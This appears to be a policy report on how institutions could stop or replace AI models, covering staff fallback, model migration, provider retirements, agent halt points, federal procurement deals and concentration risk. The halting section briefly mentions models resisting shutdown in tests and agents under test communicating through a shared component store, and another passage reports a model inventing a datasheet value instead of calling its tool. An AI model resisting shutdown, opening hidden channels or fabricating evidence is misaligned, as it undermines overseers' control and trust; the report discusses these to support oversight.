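Staff can leave for reasons other than AI, such as cutbacks. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. This means having a person check or approve what an AI system does. After cutbacks, his department no longer had the staff or contract support to do so, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (K. Sophie Will, 2026). Officials would have to let the tools "do the work, and then report back to us".

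According to Rojas, the staff cuts came first and AI was the response, whereas automation is usually described as the cause of such cuts. The effect on the manual fallback is the same, or perhaps worse, because an agency in this position has no spare staff to bring back when a model fails.

He wants agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency has sound risk management, has analysed its networks and has put a buffer zone between them and the outside. The department would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. These conditions are sensible ways to limit the damage an agent can do, but none of them ensures that staff can still do the agent's work.

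Rojas was one official speaking at a conference, mostly about IT and security, and others there disagreed. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep humans in the loop because of the security threat from AI. Other uses that officials described would be much easier to give up. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, so even if the department cut 5% of its posts because of the chatbot, overtime could probably cover most of the gap.

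### Lost people and lost practice

The queue model from the previous section shows why it matters whether an office has lost people or practice. Suppose a practised caseworker can sort 40 claims a day by hand, so 200 of them can sort 8,000. The office could sort only 4,000 a day by hand if half of them left. It would also start at 4,000 if all 200 stayed but were out of practice and managed only 20 each.

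On the first day of a stop, these two offices are equally badly off. But the rusty caseworkers get faster as they work, while the short-staffed office has to advertise, interview and train. The table is based on the assumptions that rusty staff return steadily to full speed over a 30-day stop and that nobody can hire during the stop. As before, a real fault would do 50 million dollars of harm and each case-day costs 1 dollar.

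| | Caseworkers | Claims each per day | Backlog after 30 days | Total delay | Chance of a fault that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed and practised | 200 | 40 | 60,000 | 4.5 million case-days | 9% |
| Out of practice | 200 | 20, rising to 40 | 120,000 | 16.5 million case-days | 33% |
| Short of staff | 100 | 40 | 180,000 | 35.1 million case-days | 70% |
| Both | 100 | 20, rising to 40 | 210,000 | 47.4 million case-days | 95% |

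Having staff who are out of practice does less than half as much harm as losing them, provided they regain their skills within a month. AccComp's accountants needed far longer, though their work was more complex than sorting claims. An office that has lost both staff and skills should stop using its model only if it is almost certain the model is faulty.

Losing staff and losing skills also make each other harder to reverse. New recruits usually learn from colleagues, so if the remaining caseworkers have forgotten the manual process, or never knew it, no colleague can teach them. Former staff could bring the skills back, but fewer will be available as the years pass, and those who return will need to learn the rules introduced since they left.

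The table measures only speed. People who are out of practice also make mistakes, which can stay hidden longer than a backlog. Everyone can see 120,000 waiting claims, but only a mismatch in AccComp's balance sheet revealed the missing allocations.

### A fallback that exists only on paper

Most well-run offices would have a plan for when the model fails. Under that plan, caseworkers might sort 8,000 claims a day by hand, following the handbook. The plan was accurate when it was written, but staff would not learn from their daily work that it has since become wrong. The handbook still has the old rules. The office may now have 100 caseworkers instead of the 200 in the plan, or it may still have 200, most of whom joined after the model arrived.

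Updating a contingency plan helps only up to a point, because people can write down only the steps they know about. AccComp's accountants could not have included the allocation, since they learned of it only after the software that did it was gone. The most reliable way to find such a step is to try doing the work without the software.

A plan like this can be worse than no plan, because people act on it. Suppose there is again a 40% chance that the model is wrongly rejecting claims. A manager who believes the plan's figure of 8,000 claims a day will stop the model, even if the office can sort only 4,000 and stopping it will do more harm than good. Given an accurate estimate, the manager would have left the model running and looked for another way to protect claimants, such as having the remaining caseworkers review the rejected claims.

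The plan can also do harm well before any fault appears. A finance director who reads that the office can always return to manual sorting has less reason to pay for a second model or keep an experienced team. Under Shelby's classification, which groups AI systems by how critical and replaceable they are, the office might record its model as replaceable based only on the plan. An auditor who asks for evidence of a fallback would then receive a signed, dated plan with a list of names, and might not ask how many of those people had sorted a claim by hand that year.

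## How software and data are rebuilt around a model

An office that can no longer sort claims by hand may still be able to replace a faulty model with a different one. Connecting the new model is quick. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, calls it "simple to swap out the models". It takes longer to redo everything that engineers and staff have adapted to the old model.

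### One claim's path through the office

Suppose the imaginary benefits office has used its model for two years. Its software sends each claim to the model with a prompt, a set of written instructions that the engineers have revised many times. When the model kept mistaking payslips for proof of identity, for example, they added a warning and three worked examples. These additions correct errors that this model makes, and another model will make different ones.

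*AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a single request to a business system often passes through separate prompts that check it for safety, work out what the user wants, rewrite the question, draft an answer and format it. When the model changes, engineers have to test each prompt again and may have to revise several.

Prompts written for one model usually work on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that when prompts optimised for one model were given to others, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average and 90.4% of individual answers stayed the same. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked on one model, and most of these also worked on other models. But one prompt, cut down for a Qwen model, failed on all five of the others.

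To find out how much rent the man owes, the model has to use a tool that searches the rent records. Tool connections can break in ways that are hard to see. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that extracts values from technical datasheets. Its developers used a setting that forces answers into a fixed format. With Anthropic's models, the setting affected only the final answer, but with a Qwen model running on different software, it applied from the first word and prevented the model from calling any tools. The Qwen model never opened the datasheet, and made up a value and a passage to support it. The value happened to be right, so it passed the accuracy check, and the problem showed up only in the log of tool calls. A claims model that never searched the rent records might also be right on most days.

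The program that runs the model needs permission to open those records. If the office changes provider, it has to issue new credentials and confirm that the new company is allowed to handle claimants' data. Security staff then have to approve the arrangement. The process can be very slow in the strictest settings. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

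The model's answer then goes to the case software, which might accept only the words "urgent", "ordinary" and "incomplete". If a new model writes "This claim appears to be urgent", the software can't file the claim, even though the answer is correct. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which classified such failures across nine models, argues that a system that works with several vendors must always check the output and ask again if it is wrong. Vendors offer settings that enforce a format, but the settings support different features, and the output still has to be checked.

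Suppose the model also gives each claim an urgency score out of 100, and the office promises to open anything above 80 the same day. Managers use two years of these scores to plan staffing. A new model might rank the claims in roughly the same order but score them all ten points lower, so far fewer would be opened the same day. The office would have to choose a new threshold, and managers could no longer rely on the old scores to predict next month's workload.

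Tests have the same weakness when a model marks them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models as markers, one more capable than the other. The more capable model was better at telling sound work from flawed work, and the two disagreed on 16.7% of pass-or-fail decisions at the same pass mark. An office that upgrades its marker and its claims model together will struggle to tell which one caused a change in the results.

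Finally, a caseworker reads the result. After two years with the old model, she knows which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones.

### How differently do models behave?

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what changes when a customer moves from one OpenAI model to the next and changes nothing else. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions from three public tests, and asked each question 50 times because a model's answers can vary. They counted performance on a question as better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

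| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions clearly better | Questions clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

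Every row shows worse results on some questions, even where the average rose. An office that checks only the average could approve an upgrade that handles most claims better but starts to mishandle those from, say, self-employed people.

The last row matters most for the case software. When Xu and Wu used a marking scheme that forgives small differences in format, the 3.9-point fall shrank to 0.04. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the substance of the instructions about as well as GPT-5.5 did, but it was less precise about format. A person would barely notice this, but a program that expects an exact format might reject the answer.

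These figures probably overstate the change an office would see on routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often right on some tries and wrong on others. They rejected several well-known tests that had too few such questions.

How much two models differ also depends on the kind of decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that four frontier models agreed 99.7% of the time on average when they applied stated rules to loan, medical and academic cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models incomplete medical evidence and had them choose whether to decide, ask for more information or defer. Pairs of models disagreed in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. A new model should therefore apply a rule such as "move every claim with an eviction notice to the front" much as the old one did, but it may judge differently whether a claimant has sent enough evidence.

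### Revalidation

Because of these differences, an institution has to revalidate the workflow, which means repeating the tests that showed the old model was good enough. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint did this for a service that answers questions for call-centre staff. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement.

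Verint first excluded models that failed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It then dropped two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product needs, three others because their answers were not clearly better than the old model's, and another because it was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers of the final candidates, but it was not available in all the regions. Verint chose two models to replace the old one, Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

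During testing, staff had to mark a sample of answers by hand because even the best automatic marker accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers in Verint's own test set. Verint has more than a dozen products that use such models, and it has had to replace a model roughly every 12 months.

Verint could also compare each candidate with Claude 3 Haiku on the same questions, because the old model was still running. In an emergency, a provider or a court might already have cut off the old model, and an office would have to rely on whatever answers it had saved.

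### When a change of model is routine

Verint's migration went well. Its old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new models, and adapting it produced no clear improvement. Casey and colleagues expected the replacement to be faster, cheaper and at least as good as the old model.

The changes to the code can be small too. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public records of code changes that moved open-source applications off retired models. About 78% of these applications only sent prompts to a model, and the typical change added six lines. Applications that also searched a store of documents needed 155 lines, and those that used a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the developer's own data) needed 693. Kim did not measure the time spent on testing, and few of the developers mentioned running any tests.

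Changing models can become routine if engineers design for it. They can keep the model's name in one setting, use an interface that connects to several models, check every output before another program uses it, and save a set of past cases with known answers. But Kim found that 94% of the applications had the model's name written into the source code, often in several files. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, which built its business search product on GPT-4-32k in 2023, developed a standard set of tests over a series of migrations to GPT-4.1. Tursio may soon need those tests again, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

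### The old version may be gone

If a new version causes trouble, the obvious remedy is to return to the previous one, but the provider may already have retired it. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI listed these dates among others:

| Model | Date of notice | Date of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

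The GPT-5 version on this list dates from August 2025, so it will have lasted 16 months. An office that spent a year getting it approved would have had only four months of use. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI says it retires older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, Kim reports.

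When a provider retires a model, customers also lose the versions they have fine-tuned from it. Suppose the benefits office has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its past decisions. It will lose that model on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops letting existing customers start new training through its self-service platform. OpenAI is also shutting down two supporting tools on 30 November 2026, its service for testing models and a feature that stores prompts for customers.

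OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but customers can't use them unless somebody runs the model.

Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date, typically weeks after. The share of applications that broke may be lower, because only 40% of these late changes were repairs to a working product, and some of the applications may have had no users at the time. Small open-source projects are also a poor guide to a government department with a support contract. Longer notice seems to help. Developers were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice.

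Some applications failed without anyone noticing at first. In one, the error-handling code hid the fact that the model was missing, and a dog-breed identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The benefits office could have a similar problem if its software marks a claim as ordinary whenever the model fails to respond. The office would still process claims, but the software would not mark any of them as urgent.

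The office might instead go back to the software it used before the model. Suppose this was a rules engine, a program that applied rules written by staff, such as "mark the claim urgent if the rent is two months late". The office switched it off after a year to save the licence fee, and nobody has updated its rules since. AccComp's accountants could at least open their old program after their firm dropped it. But even a working copy might not help the benefits office, because the rules engine relied on tick boxes in the application form. The office replaced those with one open question once it had a model that could read free text, so two years of claims now lack the tick-box answers that the rules engine needs.

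### Where an agent can be halted

Stopping is more complicated if the office uses an agent that sorts claims and also writes to claimants, updates their records and pays them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. The model can only request a payment, which the program then makes using its login for the payment system. The two often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt such a system.

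| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What can continue or restart |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Provider | The program can carry out instructions it has already received |
| The program's connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program can try again or use another tool |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program elsewhere, and other customers can still use the model |
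| The servers that run the model | Provider | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Installed processors keep running, because export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Effects on outside systems remain, and the power cut may damage the logs |

The list is incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared store of software components, and Perez notes that cutting off this channel would have been another way to intervene.

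The benefits office can act at two of the sites, the connections and the program's server, without waiting for its provider. It could cancel the program's login to the payment system within minutes, and payments would stop even if the model kept requesting them. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but a model's output has no effect until a program acts on it. The office needs to know every login the program holds, because if it forgets the one for the letter-printing service, letters will keep going out.

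The order of the steps also matters. If the provider cuts off the model first, the program may still hold a queue of approved payments. If the office shuts down the program's server first, the shutdown may interrupt a claim after the payment is sent but before it is recorded. A caseworker who takes over would see the claim listed as unpaid and could pay it again.

### Actions that no halt can undo

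A halt at any or all of these sites does not undo completed actions. Perez lists messages sent, orders placed, payments made, and records changed, including records in the deployer's own systems.

Suppose the agent completes 500 claims an hour from nine in the morning. At three in the afternoon, a caseworker notices that it has been misreading a new rule about rent, and the office halts it. By then it has completed 3,000 claims. If it got one in twenty wrong, 150 people have received the wrong amount and a letter explaining that amount. The office has to find those 150 among the 3,000, correct their records, write to them again, and either pay them more or ask for money back, which some will already have spent.

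To correct the agent's errors, the office needs a log of what the agent did to each claim, so shutting it down abruptly could make the repair much harder. A backup of the database would help only partly. Restoring the previous night's copy would remove the day's correct entries along with the wrong ones, and it would erase the office's records of payments that had already reached claimants' bank accounts.

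## Contracts, budgets and the interests that favour continuing

An office with practised caseworkers and software that works with any model might still find it hard to stop using AI because its budget has no money for doing the work another way. Offices often start with a trial that costs almost nothing. A year later, the office has to decide whether to pay more for a tool its staff now use every day, and it has already planned next year's work around it.

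### A dollar per agency

The largest example so far is OneGov, a programme through which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software prices for the whole US government. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic agreed to the same price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year for the same version of ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000 a year.

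Besides access, OpenAI offered training and a user community, according to GSA (2025). GSA announced a week later that Anthropic had promised technical support to help agencies put Claude into their workflows. Google's offer let federal workers create their own agents. Such help makes a product more useful to an agency and harder to give up.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, was one of the first to object. He runs Ask Sage, which sells AI services to agencies and so competes with these offers. In Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), he argued that the dollar bought only the chat interface, that agencies would still pay regular fees for secure access to the models, and that nobody knew what would happen after the first year. Garland likewise writes that the cheap offers generally left out the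 application programming interface (API), the connection an agency's own software uses to send requests to a model. Agencies need that connection to build software that can switch between suppliers. The criticism applies less to Google's deal, which included the company's AI platform and tools, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

Leaving out the API probably increased agencies' dependence on a single model in one way and reduced it in another. Agencies could not use the deals to build software that works with several models or to integrate one model deeply into their case software. Most people who used ChatGPT or Claude on these terms presumably had it as an optional assistant, which is the easiest kind of AI to give up.

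### A complaint that nobody decided

Ask Sage took its objections to GAO, which also rules on federal contract disputes. The company argued that the $1 price was inconsistent with commercial practice, that ChatGPT did not meet federal security requirements, and that agencies risked becoming locked in. It raised similar objections to the Claude deal, and later to Google's, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

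GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on 18 December 2025 without ruling on any of this. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), it reasoned that GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract held by a reseller, Carahsoft, rather than awarding a new contract to OpenAI. GAO does not normally review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only a company that could bid for that contract may ask for such a review. Ask Sage sells its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no right to protest.

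A competitor of OpenAI could not get a ruling on lock-in because both companies sell through the same reseller. A rival reseller might have had the right to ask for a ruling, but it presumably cares less which AI company wins.

### When the cheap year ended

The three deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase", as FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* records. By mid-November the terms were as follows, according to GSA and FedScoop:

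| Product | Price from August 2025 | When that price ends | Terms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% discount on usage until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 31 October 2026, after one extension | 40% discount on usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |

(GSA's original announcement gave the price of Claude as $1 per agency, whereas Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, calls the extended offer $1 per user.)

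Under the new terms, agencies pay for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose an agency has 5,000 users, and each uses tokens with a list price of $10 a month. After OpenAI's discount, the agency would pay $300,000 a year instead of $1.

The new terms make stopping easier in one respect. GSA says the OpenAI agreement has no minimum order and no spending commitment, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT also stops paying for it. With an annual subscription, it would have lost what it had paid in advance. The Claude agreement has no minimum either, and it now covers the API, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Agencies can use the discount on token usage to build the portable software that Garland wants, or to build systems that would be hard to run without Claude.

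The disadvantage is that bills become hard to predict. The analyst firm Gartner blames suppliers for being unclear about how they count and charge for tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

The price rise is also a rough test of how much agencies depend on these tools. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects a "significant slowdown" in federal AI use over the next eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If he is right, many agencies could do without much of the AI they had been using, which would be evidence against the claim that a year of low prices had locked them in. But those who needed the tools least would probably cut back first, so total use could fall by a third while a few offices still had systems they could not switch off.

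### Microsoft's free upgrades

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents an earlier technology giveaway to federal agencies, now over, as a warning about the OneGov deals. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also offered agencies its more expensive security products free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

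Agencies had refused these products for years. The products came with a licence called G5, which retailed for nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many federal employees had, and agencies already bought some of the same protection from other companies. ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer. According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted it, including all the military branches, was paying for G5 after renewing in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too.

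The consultants seem to have mattered more than the price. Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered a free one-year trial of a single security tool, and fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. For the second offer, it placed consultants inside the agencies to install the products and train staff. Salespeople then advised agencies to save money by dropping competing products, which they called redundant. An agency that followed this advice no longer had its old security tools when the free period ended.

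Microsoft's explanation is that customers kept the products because they worked. The company says that agencies were free to choose other suppliers and that it had no guarantee of renewals. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, also said that the department went ahead because it knew the products worked. The renewals alone can't settle the matter, because satisfied customers and trapped customers both renew. The hacking had also given agencies a new reason to want better security. The evidence about Microsoft's intentions is stronger: several former employees said that the company expected customers to find leaving too much trouble, and planned its sales around that. (One of the few who gave his name now works for a competitor.)

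The AI deals differ in that three suppliers made similar offers within weeks of each other. But Microsoft also agreed, in September 2025, to give its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to the government's millions of G5 users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025). Agencies that had moved to G5 through the earlier free offer therefore qualified for the Copilot offer.

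### Savings that the budget has already counted

Purchasing terms affect what an institution pays for a model. A budget can commit the institution more strongly, because it can include expected savings before anyone knows whether they are real.

Suppose the imaginary benefits office expects its model to replace 100 caseworkers, who cost $8 million a year. The model costs $2 million a year, so from January the finance ministry cuts the office's budget by the $6 million difference. The office lays off the caseworkers. In July it discovers a serious fault in the model and wants to sort claims by hand for the rest of the year.

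Half a year's wages for 100 caseworkers come to $4 million. If the office pays for the model by use, switching it off saves $1 million and leaves a gap of $3 million. If it paid for the whole year in advance, the gap is $4 million. Recruitment and training would add to either figure. The office has to take the money from another service or ask the ministry for it, and somebody has to explain why the promised savings have disappeared.

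The office's accounts leave out claimants' losses from the fault, so a manager has a budgetary reason to keep using the model but none to stop. The ministry could avoid this by cutting the budget only after the model has worked for a year, or by keeping some of the expected savings in reserve.

The budget cut can also be larger than the saving. If the model turns out to do the work of only 50 caseworkers, the office has still lost $6 million and must cut something else to make up the difference. Those cuts may include the staff it would need to go back to working without the model.

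GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they gave roughly 3.5 million employees access, or about $400 in savings per employee. GSA presumably compared the deal prices with normal prices, even for employees whose agencies would never have paid the normal price. An agency that stopped using the product would lose the discount, but that would not leave a deficit in its budget. Stopping becomes expensive when an agency has saved money by cutting posts, and GSA's total does not show how much agencies have saved that way.

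### Who would object to stopping

Suppliers have the most obvious interest in continued use, and Microsoft acted on it. According to three people who worked in sales, a vice president asked his staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would start paying when the free period ended. Microsoft replied that every industry makes forecasts. AI companies also court federal customers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* reports that Anthropic held an event for federal workers at Washington's Union Station soon after its 2025 deal, and that its chief executive gave a speech there. Anthropic now plans a programme to help agencies implement Claude. It sued when the government ordered agencies in 2026 to stop using its products.

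Officials who champion a project put their reputations at stake, and sometimes their budgets. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try models from several companies. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* reports that the platform was free for a year, but that on 1 September 2026 GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had said in May that the value agencies found in the platform would help determine how large his team needed to be. A team that depends on fees has a reason to want agencies to keep using AI, although nothing suggests that this team has opposed stopping.

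Contractors that build a model into their own products may care less about which model they use. The State Department's internal chatbot uses Palantir's software and several companies' models, so Palantir could keep its customer when the department removed Claude. Such a contractor would have more to lose from an order to stop using AI altogether.

The evidence about users is the weakest. One former Microsoft sales leader expected them to say "Don't take it away from me" once they were used to the free product. Garland predicts that people will become attached to AI tools that flatter them and that this "emotional incumbency" will make agencies reluctant to drop the tools, but he offers no measurements. When the Treasury's engineers lost Claude in 2026, a spokesman told FedScoop that they moved easily to other coding tools.

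Critics of these arrangements can have commercial interests too. Ask Sage would gain if agencies bought fewer cheap ChatGPT logins. Justin Herman works for Cognition, which sells AI coding agents. He told the November conference where Thomas spoke that contracts based on consumption tend to increase consumption, and he would prefer agencies to pay fixed prices for results. His argument is still plausible, because a supplier paid for every token has little reason to help a customer use fewer.

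### Rules on leaving a supplier

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-22, which OMB issued in April 2025 and GSA still cited in September 2026. It tells agencies buying AI to guard against lock-in through contract terms on knowledge transfer, moving data and models to another supplier, and clear pricing. It applies to contracts whose bidding began from about October 2025, and to later renewals. The first OneGov deals came weeks too early to be covered, and GSA made them by changing an existing contract. The memorandum also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, although agencies may find these especially hard to replace.

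GSA says its OneGov deals support M-25-22. The terms it has announced for ChatGPT and Claude cover price, access, training and data protection, but not help with moving to another supplier. The full contracts may contain more. In 2026, GSA also proposed a standard contract clause on AI, with rules on who owns the data and how suppliers may handle it. It did not include the clause in its notice of the June 2026 update to its standard contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Garland thinks that even a good clause on data ownership would not solve the problem of switching suppliers, because an agency's fine-tuned models, search indexes and custom agents work only on the platform where it built them.

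Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch supplier or move the work to their own machines. These services probably include most AI models rented over the internet. Contracts can require at most two months' notice. The old supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and let the customer retrieve its data for at least another 30 days. If 30 days is technically impossible, the supplier may take up to seven months to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch, though they may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

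The Act has already had some effect on prices. In early 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped charging customers to transfer their data out when leaving their clouds for good, and Amazon linked its decision to the Act. But transferring data is a small part of replacing a model. The Act does not pay for testing a new model or rehiring caseworkers, and it does not require suppliers to hand over their trade secrets.

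Governments can also obtain AI without an ordinary purchase. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, British officials describe their work with AI suppliers as "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further. An office with such an agreement would need to check whether it includes any terms on leaving.

### The case for bulk deals

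Supporters of OneGov have a strong argument about price. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, asked whether 50 agencies should negotiate separately for similar services or one buyer should negotiate for all of them. He was defending cloud deals, but the same reasoning applies to AI. FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports a GSA estimate that agencies can save 70% to 90% on tools they already use. Smeltzer said some agencies had used the OneGov prices to negotiate better contracts of their own.

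A cheap trial also lets an agency test whether a tool is useful before committing to a long contract. GSA gives this reason for the original deals, and it is a good one, because an agency that had to sign a five-year contract before trying a model would find it harder to leave.

Buying from several suppliers has also helped. Anthropic matched OpenAI's price within a week, Google undercut both, and all three were still offering large discounts more than a year later. When agencies had to remove Claude, the Treasury could move its engineers to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and a person familiar with the State Department's chatbot said the order had proved the value of using several models. But an individual system may still depend on one model, even when a central price list includes three suppliers. NASA used Claude for one chatbot and planned to use it for another, and it was unclear whether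 either had a replacement ready.

Trials can also be shorter than a year. US AI, a small company unconnected with GSA's similarly named platform, offers agencies two-week, $1 pilots of a system that works with a choice of approved models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*. Two weeks may be too short to discover a model's rarer faults, but an office is unlikely to lose its caseworkers or their skills in that time.

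## When many institutions share one model

When US agencies had to drop Claude in 2026, the Treasury moved about 100 engineers to tools from OpenAI and Google, which would have added little to those companies' workload. The move would have been much harder if every other Claude customer had needed a substitute in the same week. Financial regulators already worry about how many firms rely on the same few providers, and even an office that has prepared well for its own exit faces this problem.

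### Everyone needs a substitute at once

Suppose three companies supply all the AI that institutions use, and each runs at 80% of its capacity. The largest does 40% of the work. If a regulator suspends its model, the other two can take on only three-eighths of that work, because they already do 60% of the total and can do at most 75%.

Real companies may have less room than that. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscriptions when Kimi K3 became popular. According to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic încheie un acord cu SpaceX*, Anthropic acknowledged in spring 2026 that demand for Claude had strained its infrastructure. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

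The total delay depends heavily on how providers share out scarce capacity. Suppose eight offices identical to the thinly staffed benefits office all lose their model for 30 days. Each receives 10,000 claims a day and can sort 4,000 by hand. If three offices get a full replacement and five get nothing, the total delay is about 176 million case-days. If every office gets three-eighths of the capacity it needs, each can process about 7,900 claims a day, and the total falls to about 38 million. Sharing evenly works better because it makes use of the caseworkers in all eight offices, and because delay grows faster than the backlog. But providers have no obvious reason to do this. They would more likely serve their largest customers first, or those who had paid to reserve capacity.

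The shortage could also be milder. Many people who use AI for drafting can wait a month. If half the displaced work is optional, the remaining companies have room for three-quarters of the rest. The grounded company still has its data centres, so it could rent them to a rival, or run an older model on them if that model doesn't have the same fault.

A rival's model might have the same fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a regulator suspends one model for misreading a benefit rule, many customers may move to another that misreads it in the same way. If the regulator suspends both, there may be no substitute. A security hole in one company's servers is easier to deal with, because customers can escape it by switching companies.

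### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more experience withdrawing one product from many users. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March because it wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause. It changed its mind when satellite data and wreckage from Ethiopia suggested they did. In the meantime, Boeing's chief executive had phoned President Trump to vouch for the plane.

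The FAA's earlier hesitation did more damage. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened before the new software was ready. An office that keeps using a faulty model during repairs takes the same kind of risk, though usually with less at stake.

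The grounding of the 737 MAX covered 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, less than 2% of the world's airliners. Southwest, the largest American operator, had 34 of them, which flew under 5% of its daily flights. American Airlines used its 24 for about 85 of its 6,700 daily flights. The airlines cancelled some flights and kept older planes in service longer. They had an unusually good way to roll back, because the previous generation of 737 was still flying and the same pilots could fly it.

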